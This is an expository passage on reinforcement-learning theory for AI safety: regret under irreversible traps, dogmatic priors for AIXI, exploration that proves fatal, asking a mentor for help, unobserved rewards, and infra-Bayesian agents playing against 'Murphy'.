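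Even a check that used the true reward rule allowed many deaths when it permitted actions with up to a 10 per cent chance of harm each. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk of death 25 times has a 93 per cent chance of dying.

Limiting overcaution is still an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict that harmless actions are harmful, which can paralyse the agent as Bayesian paranoia does. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

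## What happens when mistakes are irreversible or rewards are unseen?

In a bandit problem, an agent that pulls the wrong lever loses a little reward and can pull a different one next time. Regret bounds for bandits depend on being able to try again, which many real tasks don't allow. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car crash, which no amount of good driving afterwards can make up for.

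### One choice that lasts for ever

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reduces the problem to two environments. In environment 1, taking action A on the first step puts the agent permanently in a state with the best reward, say 1 per step, while action B puts it permanently in a state with a reward of 0. In environment 2, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in before its first action, and it can't use what it learns afterwards to undo that action.

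Suppose a policy takes A with probability q. Its regret per step is 1 − q in environment 1 and q in environment 2, however long the horizon. These add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more. No policy therefore has vanishing regret in both environments, so the class is not learnable, even though it has only two members.

A Bayes-optimal policy still exists for every prior. An agent that assigns probability 0.7 to environment 1 takes A and has a Bayesian regret of 0.3 per step, which never shrinks. In general, with probability p on environment 1, the lowest Bayesian regret per step is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Its maximum is ½, at p = ½. This is also the minimax regret per step, which the agent achieves by tossing a fair coin.

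So the minimax equality holds here as it does for bandits, but the common value grows like T/2 instead of √T. Dividing by the prior weight also remains valid, but the resulting bound is uninformative. Dividing 0.3 by environment 2's weight of 0.3 gives a bound of 1 per step, which is the regret of an agent stuck in the bad state.

Theorists mostly assume away irreversible mistakes. Some require that an informed agent could get from any state to any other, and others periodically reset the agent to the start. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy observes that most methods with proven guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training. The first assumption is especially hard to defend when the environment contains other agents, because they remember what happened. Every interaction with them is irreversible unless their memories can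 be erased, and if the agent can erase them, Kosoy notes, conventional learning theory breaks down in other ways.

### Priors that can make AIXI do anything

A Bayes-optimal policy is still well defined in environments with traps, but the prior then has far more influence. Leike and Hutter (2015) show how large that influence can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior.

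The construction starts with any computable policy π and any universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment. It then adds extra weight to one environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture of environments while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. In the new mixture, this environment has weight 1/(1 + ε) and the original mixture has weight ε/(1 + ε).

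With ε = 0.01, the punishing environment gets about 99 per cent of the prior weight. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects at most 0.0099 from deviating from π. As long as it expects more than 0.01 from following π, that is its only optimal action. Experience doesn't change the weights, because the punishing environment and the original mixture make identical predictions as long as the agent follows π. The designer of the prior can protect any policy they like in this way.

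The protected policy π can be poor. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent guesses a sequence of bits and earns a reward of 1 for each correct guess, but π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would average 1/3 per step, while tossing a coin would average 1/2. An AIXI that maximized only the next reward would not be stuck with π, because the threat of a bad future would not affect its choices.

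The same prior does almost no harm to an agent that only predicts. The new mixture gives every sequence of observations at least 1/101 of the probability that the original mixture gave it, so its total log loss is at most 6.7 bits higher than the original's. Leike and Hutter make the general point that switching to a different universal Turing machine changes the number of errors in sequence prediction by at most a constant, but no such result can hold for AIXI's reward.

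Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its average reward under a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score by definition if the measure and the agent use the same prior. If they use different ones, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores close to the maximum under some universal prior.

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy dominates it, and this property didn't seem to depend on the prior. But in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. For a rival to dominate a policy π, the two must act differently after some history. The class contains an environment that produces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as π does and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there, so it doesn't dominate π.

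The complete class theorem's link between undominated policies and priors is therefore of little use in this class. Leike and Hutter prove that if the agent has a finite lifetime, then for any policy there is a universal prior that makes the policy's actions the only optimal ones throughout that lifetime. Requiring a policy to be undominated, or to be optimal for some prior, rules out no policies.

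The result has an exception when the agent can always return to every state and its effective horizon keeps growing. The Bayes-optimal policy then approaches the best achievable value, so a bad prior delays learning but can't prevent it.

Even with a good prior, traps make the Bayes-optimal policy NP-hard to approximate. An agent that can recover from any mistake can use a crude trial phase, like the one in the two-lever example. If some trials are fatal, an agent has to work out beforehand which ones are worth the risk and in what order to try them. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy calls Bayes-optimality without learnability both too weak, because it guarantees nothing in a specific environment, and too strong, because it is intractable to compute.

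### Judging an agent from where it stands

Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proposed a more forgiving standard in 2011. Regret compares the agent with someone who knew the environment from the first step. Asymptotic optimality compares it with the best that anyone could do from the agent's present position. Let V^π(h) be the expected discounted future reward of policy π after history h, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V⋆(h) be the most that any policy could expect from there. The shortfall at time t is

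V⋆(h_t) − V^π(h_t)

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, this shortfall goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the shortfall over time goes to zero.

Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3, and an agent pulls the better one except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 bad pulls in the first million steps, so its average shortfall tends to zero, as weak optimality requires. But with a fixed discount factor, each bad pull causes the same shortfall as the last, so the agent is not strongly optimal.

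An agent in a trap can easily pass both tests. In the two-environment problem, all actions are equally good after the first step, so an agent that receives a reward of 0 forever is doing as well as any agent could from there.

AIXI doesn't always meet even this standard, because it may stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an example in which an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions. The first always gives a reward of ½. The second either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to the second action always giving 0 and spreads the rest over the possible starting steps, with most of it on early ones.

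Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile, since a policy that does so has an expected value of about 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the action will ever give one falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries it again. If the second action starts to give rewards at step 200, the agent will get half the reward it could for the rest of its life. This is not a trap, because the agent could have switched at any moment. An agent with a discount factor closer to 1 would keep trying for longer, so the example is compatible with the theorem that Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable class as the discount factor approaches 1.

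Other agents do pass, by exploring even when a Bayes-optimal agent would consider it a waste. BayesExp, which is weakly asymptotically optimal, explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Strong asymptotic optimality is impossible only for deterministic agents, although Leike and Hutter, citing Lattimore and Hutter, listed it as impossible without that restriction. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents a randomising agent called Inq that achieves it.

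### Why enough exploration is fatal

Cohen and colleagues proved that passing these tests is dangerous. If the true environment never offers a way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, then for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either experience the event or lose access to it. The most important such event is the agent's own destruction.

The proof uses the size of the hypothesis class. For any computable sequence of actions, the class includes an environment that is identical to the true one until the agent has carried out that sequence, say, ten times in a certain kind of situation, and then gives the maximum reward forever. An agent that stops at nine has seen nothing to rule this environment out, and would miss the permanent reward if it were in it. To be asymptotically optimal there, it has to try a tenth time. The same reasoning applies to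 an eleventh time and every later one.

The agent therefore repeatedly tries every computable sequence of actions, as long as the right situation keeps recurring. If one sequence has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000, and that chance goes to zero as the attempts continue.

The agent can avoid destruction only if opportunities to destroy itself stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because any capable agent in the real world has the means to destroy itself. Their example is that psychiatric hospitals treat even pens as a risk. They prove a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, about opportunities that recur with a positive long-run frequency.

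One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Although it bothered him that he might be missing out, he thought it unlikely and never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

The theorem doesn't limit how long the destruction takes, so it could come later than anyone cares about. It also assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance, so it doesn't apply to an agent that considers a well-chosen smaller class. Still, it makes AIXI's tendency to stop exploring look more reasonable. Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that AIXI may decide, depending on its prior and its experience, that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

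If even weak asymptotic optimality demands too much, one could look for a weaker criterion. A reader who raised this idea in an online discussion of the paper found it hard to define one without ending up with expected utility. In any particular environment, the best policy is one that happens to make all the right choices, even if only by lucky guessing. To rule out lucky guessing, one has to evaluate a policy across many environments, weighted by how plausible each seems to the designer, which amounts to taking a Bayesian average.

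Limiting the length of the agent's program can keep it from having the right answer built in. If the best policy takes 1,000 symbols to write down and the agent starts with 100, the policy won't fit. But this limit does nothing in the two-environment trap, where "always take A" and "always take B" are both very short. Limiting the agent's running time doesn't help there either, because guessing is fast.

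### Asking for help

Giving the agent a source of information about the traps avoids this drift towards averaging. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy lets the agent delegate individual decisions to an adviser. The hypothesis class is a finite set of environments, each with finitely many states that the agent can observe. The adviser must never take an unsafe action and must have some chance of taking the best one, but it doesn't have to be good on average.

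A simple invented case shows why such a weak adviser is enough. An agent repeatedly faces the same choice among many actions, some of which lead to a reward of 0 for ever. The adviser chooses only safe actions, and picks the best one 1 per cent of the time. If the agent delegates 1,375 times, the chance that it has never seen the best action is about 1 in a million. It can then treat every unseen action as a possible trap and learn which of the others gives the highest reward, as in an ordinary bandit problem, so it ends up choosing far better than its adviser. Over a million steps, the delegations add at most 1,375 to its regret, and the risk of having missed the best action adds about 1.

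Kosoy's agent handles many states and keeps a Bayesian posterior over possible environments. According to Plaut and colleagues, its regret per step goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, and the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. The result covers only traps the adviser knows about. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy describes the outcome as a policy that is Bayes-optimal for the adviser's beliefs, although the adviser couldn't have worked it out alone. The agent is thus guaranteed to converge, but to a standard that still depends on a prior.

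Cohen and colleagues extend the idea to all computable environments with an agent called Mentee, which defers to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot by deferring. Its prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Unlike Kosoy's agent, it isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum. It also isn't guaranteed to be safe in general, because it could still enter a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

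Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than BayesExp, Inq, a Thompson-sampling agent and its own mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

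In large environments, an agent may never see the same state twice, so it can't wait for the mentor to demonstrate what to do in each one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) first consider an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. They show that, in general, the agent must either keep asking for help forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, the agent can make both its extra risk and its rate of asking go to zero.

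The 2025 paper turns this into a regret bound on reward. It describes each state by n numbers, so that states have distances between them, and assumes that the mentor's advice carries over to nearby states. If μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in state s, and π is the mentor's policy, then

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

An agent in state s can therefore do what the mentor would do in a nearby state s′ almost as safely as it can follow the mentor's advice for s. For example, a doctor's judgement about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably applies to a similar 3.1 mm spot.

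At each step, the agent predicts what the mentor would do. If the mentor has already chosen that action in a state within a set distance of the current one, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, with n = 1 and a million steps, the distance limit is 0.001 and the agent acts on about 32 wrong predictions. Each adds at most about 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of at most about 0.03. A catastrophe can lose up to a million steps of reward, so the regret can reach about 32,000. The total extra risk, not just the risk per step, therefore has to shrink as the horizon grows.

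In general, both the regret and the number of questions grow at most like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The exponent is ¾ for n = 1 but 21/22 for n = 10. With ten numbers per state and a million steps, the bounds are about 534,000, so the agent might ask for help more than half the time. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that data collected beforehand could improve them.

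This result needs no prior over environments and holds in every environment that meets the assumptions. But the benchmark for regret is the mentor's reward, not the best possible reward. In the two-environment trap, the agent asks once and copies the answer, so if the mentor chooses the bad state, the agent follows and has zero regret. Kosoy's agent can do better because Kosoy assumes more about the adviser. The agent in the 2025 paper also has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation, and nobody knows how to build a detector that reliable.

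A mentor may also be expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) lets the agent abstain instead of asking, so it does nothing when an input looks too unfamiliar. Algorithms like UCB do the opposite and treat uncertainty optimistically. Abstaining helps only if doing nothing is safe, which it might not be in the middle of an operation. The two-environment trap doesn't include an option to abstain.

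### Rewards that the agent never sees

Even when every mistake is reversible, an agent can fail to learn if it can't observe how well it is doing. Kosoy's example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to prevent malaria in Africa. She cares about saving lives, but she may never find out whether she saved any.

An obvious fix is to replace the unseen reward with its expected value given what the agent has observed. The agent can calculate this value, so the problem looks like ordinary reinforcement learning again. The replacement doesn't change any policy's expected utility under the prior, but it changes Bayesian regret because it changes the benchmark.

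For example, suppose Alice donates to charity A or charity B every year for 100 years. Under hypothesis 1, to which she assigns probability 0.7, a donation to A saves ten lives and a donation to B saves none. Under hypothesis 2, the reverse is true. She gets no feedback, so whichever hypothesis is true, her expected reward stays at 7 lives per year for A and 3 for B.

Always giving to A saves an average of 700 lives, counted with either the original reward or its replacement. Someone who knew the true hypothesis would save 1,000, so Alice's true Bayesian regret is 300. After the replacement, even that person would earn only 7 per year, because the new reward doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true. Alice's regret therefore falls to 0, and the problem appears to be solved even though nobody can learn it.

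Now suppose she can also spend a year visiting the projects. She saves nobody that year but finds out which charity works.

| Situation and policy | Average lives saved | Bayesian regret, true reward | Bayesian regret, expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visits possible, always A | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| No visits possible, always B | 300 | 700 | 400 |
| Visits possible, always A | 700 | 300 | 290 |
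| Visits possible, visit first and then give to the better charity | 990 | 10 | 0 |

With visits, the benchmark for the expected reward is 990. Even someone who knew the truth would have to make the visit, because the expected reward of the right charity rises to 10 only after the evidence arrives.

In each situation, the two regret columns differ by the same amount for every policy, 300 without visits and 10 with them. The replacement therefore never changes which policy is Bayes-optimal, but it can change the regret under a single hypothesis. When visits are possible and Alice always gives to A, her true regret is 0 under hypothesis 1 and 1,000 under hypothesis 2, but with the expected reward it is 290 under both. We can infer little about true regret from a bound on regret computed with the expected reward, because the expected reward has already averaged over the hypotheses. *The Learning-Theoretic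 Agenda* gives this as a reason for building a theory in which utility can depend directly on things the agent doesn't observe.

An agent can learn under such a theory only if some experiment can reveal the reward, as Alice's visit does. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* defines a class of reward functions that depend only on how the environment would respond to the agent's actions, and proves that for each of them some experiment gives an estimate of the reward that is correct on average. The experiment itself may reduce the reward. In one of Kosoy's examples, a machine makes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look ruins the paperclips.

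Kosoy then proves a bound on Bayesian regret for agents that can see which state they are in but don't know how much that state is worth. An example is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell them apart by colour but doesn't know which metal is heavier. The bound requires that the experiment ends within a limited expected time and that the environment has no traps.

A bodyguard robot that might have to block a bullet with its own body faces both problems. Its destruction is irreversible, and the robot won't be there to see whether the person survived. Kosoy suggests combining unseen rewards with delegation to an adviser. The essay doesn't prove that such an agent could learn, but Kosoy thinks it plausible as long as the agent has a safe way to estimate its reward while it is still working.

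## What happens when no hypothesis is true?

Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable class, but that theorem applies only when the true environment is in the class. Learning theorists call such a setting realizable, and any other setting nonrealizable. Almost any agent in the physical world is in a nonrealizable setting, where low regret on every hypothesis may imply nothing about how well the agent does in the true environment.

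### Why the truth is usually missing

The simplest reason that an agent may have no true hypothesis is a lack of computing power. To plan with a hypothesis, an agent must work out roughly what to do if that hypothesis were true. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that this usually means being able to simulate the hypothesis. A robot can't simulate the room it stands in atom by atom, so every hypothesis it can use is a simplification.

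An agent that is part of its environment would also need a perfect model of itself, but Kosoy explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP why it can't have one. If a hypothesis predicted exactly what the agent would do, the agent could look up the prediction and do the opposite. The agent also has to work with many hypotheses at once, which takes more computation than any one of them, so its hypothesis class can't contain an exact model of it.

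Other agents cause similar trouble. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, then Alice has to simulate Bob simulating Alice, and so on without end. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. A solution would be a broad, natural class of strategies that also contains a strategy for learning to play well against every member. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the problem as still open. In a partial solution by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, the agents consult a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. But there are many such oracles, and all the agents have to use the same one, so someone would have to coordinate their designs in advance. Even AIXI has the grain of truth problem, because it isn't computable and a world with two AIXIs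 is therefore outside the class of computable environments that each of them considers.

Pathak doubted that an agent always needs to be able to simulate the truth. Suppose a machine takes in a network and returns either the size of the largest group of nodes that are all linked to each other, or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are NP-hard to compute. Yet an agent can tell which rule the machine follows by submitting ten nodes that are all linked to each other, because the first rule gives 10 and the second gives 1. A reply in the same discussion accepted the example but called such cases rare. It is very implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

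Having no true hypothesis does not always matter. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers an agent that watches a coin and assumes it has a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely at first. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the agent's forecast settles at 50 per cent, which is the best that any fixed bias could do. But if the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, then at the end of each run the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear in the next run. Someone who always bet on the side the agent favoured would be wrong for the first third of every run, or about 350,000 times in the first million tosses, compared with 19 times for someone who always bet on whatever came up last.

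### Low regret on every bandit, failure on a simple pattern

An agent that acts can do much worse. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which there is nothing to learn. Action A costs nothing, action B costs 1, and the agent knows this. On each turn it also sees a 0 or a 1, which has no effect on its losses. The hypothesis class contains only bandits, so under every hypothesis each observation depends only on the current action and on chance. Now consider this policy:

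- Play B for as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.
- After the first break in the pattern, play A for ever.

If the observations are tosses of a fair coin, the pattern has an even chance of breaking on each turn, so the policy plays B twice on average. That average is at most 2.2 for any bandit. The policy therefore does very well on the hypothesis class, where its regret stays below a small constant however long it runs. But in an environment that alternates between 0 and 1, the policy plays B for ever and has a regret of 10,000 after 10,000 turns.

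A little noise in the environment wouldn't prevent the failure, because the policy could still fail when the pattern has a few deviations. Broadening the class only changes which sequences the policy can fail on. For example, environments with finitely many hidden states can easily produce an alternating sequence. If the class includes them, the policy can instead fail on a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (a number not divisible by any square above 1, such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7) and a 0 elsewhere. A simple rule generates this sequence, but every hypothesis in the broader class makes a long stretch of it extremely unlikely.

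Matolcsi admits that the example feels contrived, since it's hard to see why training would produce an agent with this flaw. But a regret bound over the class doesn't rule out such an agent.

### Promises that nobody keeps

Bayes-optimality rules out this flaw in some cases. Suppose that, under every hypothesis, the agent's actions don't affect what it observes, and that at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence of observations nonzero probability. A Bayes-optimal agent then never plays B, because switching to A would lower its expected loss after any history. The argument fails if the agent thinks its actions might influence later observations.

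In Matolcsi's second example, the observations spell out messages in Morse code. The numbers here are invented. The agent loses 1 each turn it plays B, as before, and gains 3 each time it sees one particular observation, gold. At turn 1,000 it receives a promise that if it plays B until turn 2,000, it will see gold on every turn from then until turn 4,000. The agent complies and no gold appears. The next message contains an apology and a promise of gold from turn 4,000 to turn 8,000 if the agent plays B until turn 4,000. This continues, with the times doubling in each new message. In fact the agent's actions have no effect and gold never appears.

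Suppose that under hypothesis k, which has a prior weight of 2^(−k), the first k − 1 promises are false and the next one is true. Suppose also that the messages are far less likely under all other hypotheses. The agent then gives the next promise a probability of one half, however many have failed. It gives up n by complying with a promise made at turn n, and expects to receive 3n in return, so it complies as long as enough of its life remains to collect the gold. With a lifetime of a million turns, it plays B from turn 1,000 to turn 512,000. With a longer lifetime, it complies for longer and still wastes at least about three eighths of its life.

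The class contains no traps and is learnable, because each promise concerns a fixed stretch of time that becomes negligible as the lifetime grows. The agent fails only because "every promise is false" isn't in the class. If that hypothesis had a prior weight of one in a million, the agent would stop complying after 21 broken promises, and a longer lifetime would not add to its loss.

A result about prediction gives some reason to hope that a prior favouring simplicity would protect the agent. In 2011 Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied sequences in which every even-numbered bit is the same while the odd bits follow any pattern, even an incomputable one. They proved that a version of Solomonoff's method eventually predicts the even bits correctly, so messages in the odd bits can't mislead it forever. They left open what happens if the even bits are random with fixed odds. Matolcsi is also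 unsure whether the result extends to agents that act, because a pure predictor has no future reward to gain by believing a promise.

### Allowing for the distance to the nearest hypothesis

When statisticians can't assume that any hypothesis is true, they usually ask for an agnostic guarantee, under which the agent may lose more the further the truth is from its nearest hypothesis. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers bounds on regret of this form:

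R(π, μ⋆) ≤ f(T) + C · T · min over μ in the class of D(μ, μ⋆)

Here μ⋆ is the true environment, D measures the distance between two environments, C is a constant and f(T) grows more slowly than T. If the class contains μ⋆, the last term is zero and an ordinary regret bound remains.

For example, let D be the largest difference between two environments' probabilities for any event on the next step. Suppose an agent assumes that its levers have fixed payout rates, but the real rates drift by up to 0.01 in either direction. The agent may overrate the lever it pulls by 0.01 and underrate another by 0.01, so C = 2 and the bound allows an extra loss of 200 over 10,000 steps. The bound is useful only when some hypothesis is close to the truth. For the alternating sequence, the nearest bandit is a fair coin at a distance of ½, so the bound allows a loss of 1 per step, and the policy with the strange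 flaw still satisfies it.

Few such bounds exist for reinforcement learning. Appel and Kosoy (2025) object in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that these bounds typically need a hypothesis that is accurate in every state, while realistic approximations are accurate only in certain regions. Kosoy and Pathak add that agnostic learning is often computationally intractable even for classification tasks that are easy when some hypothesis is true. In reinforcement learning, it usually also needs an infeasible amount of data.

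A low average regret under the prior limits regret only in the environments included in the average. An environment outside the class isn't included, however close it is to one of the hypotheses. So, as far as Kosoy can tell, Bayes-optimality doesn't imply an agnostic bound. There is no obvious agnostic version of Bayesian regret either.

A small made-up example supports her, at least for the distance just defined. Each number is the probability that a lever gives a reward of 1.

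| | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Truth | 0.999 | 0 |

With an even prior, the agent starts on the left, wins repeatedly and becomes confident in hypothesis 1. After about 1,000 pulls on average, the lever fails once. Hypothesis 1 gave this a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule eliminates it for good. The agent is now certain of hypothesis 2, moves to the right lever and never wins again. Over a million steps it earns about 1,000 instead of 999,000. The truth is only 0.001 away from hypothesis 1, so an agnostic bound with C = 2 would allow an extra loss of about 2,000. (If D were the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the hypothesis, the distance would be infinite and the bound would promise nothing.)

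### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy's proposed solution. Its hypotheses don't have to describe the whole environment, because each one can be a credal set containing every distribution with some property. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits, where the hypothesis "every even bit is 0" becomes the set of all distributions that make this certain. The odd bits are random in some of these distributions and follow incomputable patterns in others. An agent can hold this hypothesis without being able to predict the odd bits, and the hypothesis is true whenever the even bits are all 0.

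Replacing the set with a weighted average of its members wouldn't work, because the average would again make definite forecasts about the odd bits. Measuring ordinary regret over a credal set of priors, as Pathak suggested, doesn't help either, because all the priors still cover only environments in the class.

For an agent that acts, a hypothesis Λ has to specify which distributions are possible after each action. Kosoy calls such a hypothesis a law. The agent judges a policy by its reward in the worst environment that the law allows:

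V(π, Λ) = min over μ in Λ of U(π, μ)

Infra-Bayesian regret is the gap between this value and the best that any policy could guarantee under the same law:

regret under Λ = [max over π′ of V(π′, Λ)] − V(π, Λ)

The agent also has an ordinary prior β over laws, and an infra-Bayes-optimal policy maximises Σ β(Λ) V(π, Λ). So it takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses. Infra-Bayesian regret is never negative, so dividing by the prior weight still works. Matolcsi notes that the theorems about learnable classes also still hold, with the same proofs.

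Suppose that under one law, the left lever pays at least 70 per cent of the time and the right lever is unconstrained. Always pulling left gives the best guarantee under this law, 0.7 per step. An agent that learns the law will earn about that much or more, even if the right lever's behaviour is too complicated to model. But if the right lever always pays, the agent could earn 0.3 less per step than it would by pulling right and still have no regret under this law.

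*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows how the worst-case rule protects an agent from a clever opponent. Omega knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions and asks Bob one of them. Bob can bet on his answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. He is a Bayesian who thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and he assumes that his choice of answer has no influence on the truth, so he expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega is good at predicting people, and asks Bob a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob has only a 1 in 4 chance of being right about both questions, so on average he loses 47.5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way in which Omega might choose the question. Some of these give any bet a negative expected payoff, so she refuses to play.

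### Updating without abandoning the plan

A Bayesian agent acts the same way whether it plans its whole life in advance or updates as it goes. An agent with a credal set can abandon a good plan if it updates in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set.

For example, suppose a fair coin sends the agent to room 1 or room 2. In room 1, it can take a guaranteed reward of 3 or pull a lever. In room 2, it has no choice. The credal set contains two distributions, P and Q, and all mixtures of them. Under P, the lever gives a reward of 8 and room 2 gives 0. Under Q, the lever gives 0 and room 2 gives 10.

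| | Under P | Under Q | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss: plan to pull the lever | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Before the toss: plan to take the safe 3 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| In room 1, after ordinary updating: pull the lever | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| In room 1, after ordinary updating: take the safe 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The agent plans to pull the lever, because room 2 compensates it if Q is true. Once it is in room 1, an agent that updates in the ordinary way forgets about room 2 and takes the safe 3. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by storing two extra numbers with each distribution. The first is a multiplier m, the probability that the distribution gave to what the agent has now seen. The second is an offset b, the expected reward from everything that might have happened but didn't, weighted by its probability. The agent then maximises

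min over the set of [ m × (expected reward from here on) + b ]

In room 1, P has m = ½ and b = 0, and Q has m = ½ and b = 5. The lever is then worth the smaller of 4 and 5, and the safe option is worth the smaller of 1.5 and 6.5, the same as before the toss. Plans stay consistent because the expression in brackets is the original expected reward, split into the branch that happened and the branches that didn't. An agent with a single distribution doesn't need b, because adding the same constant to every option never changes the ranking. Kosoy reports that the rule is equivalent to one the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described in different mathematical language.

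The offset makes an infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs depend on its rewards. It also makes the agent keep promises that no longer benefit it. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. An agent that would pay gains $499,950 on average. Once the coin lands heads, an agent that considers only that outcome refuses to pay, while one that also keeps track of the tails outcome pays.

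Kosoy deals with predictors in general by using a law under which the predictor may predict anything, but the agent gets an infinite reward if a prediction is wrong. Since the agent prepares only for the worst case, it acts as if every prediction will be correct. The method fails when the agent's reward depends on what it would do in a situation that never arises under its policy.

### A game against Murphy

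An infra-Bayesian agent behaves as if an opponent who knows its policy picked the worst environment that the true law allows. Kosoy and Matolcsi call this opponent Murphy. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy points out that infra-Bayesianism is therefore still a form of expected-utility maximisation, in a zero-sum game against Murphy. Within a single law, the criterion is the maximin value, so if the law allows an environment with no rewards, the agent has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

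This game also makes it possible to express agnostic regret. Turn each environment μ in the old class into a law Λ_μ under which Murphy may replace μ with any environment ν, but has to pay the agent in proportion to the distance between them. One way to write the value of a policy is

V(π, Λ_μ) = min over ν of [ U(π, ν) + c · T · D(ν, μ) ]

The true environment μ⋆ is one of the environments Murphy can choose, so the agent's real reward is at least V(π, Λ_μ) − c · T · D(μ⋆, μ). It therefore falls short of the best guarantee by at most the agent's regret under Λ_μ plus c · T · D(μ⋆, μ). For the drifting levers, c = 1 leads to the earlier bound with C = 2. The distance term is an offset, like b in the update rule, so representing these laws requires the more general objects, not just credal sets.

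In the example with the lever that fails once in 1,000 pulls, an agent could no longer give up on the left lever after a single failure. Under the law built from hypothesis 1, Murphy can cause such failures if he adds 0.001 per step to the agent's reward. An agent that then switches permanently to the right lever gets about 2,000 over a million steps, including the added reward, while one that stays on the left is guaranteed a million. Giving up therefore has enormous regret under this law.

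Each law also contributes a term to an average, so Bayesian regret is useful again. An infra-Bayes-optimal policy has low regret under each law with enough prior weight, so it satisfies an agnostic bound. Low average regret therefore implies a guarantee here, which it did not for ordinary Bayesians, but the agent now has to plan against an adversary.

### Theorems for bandits and beyond

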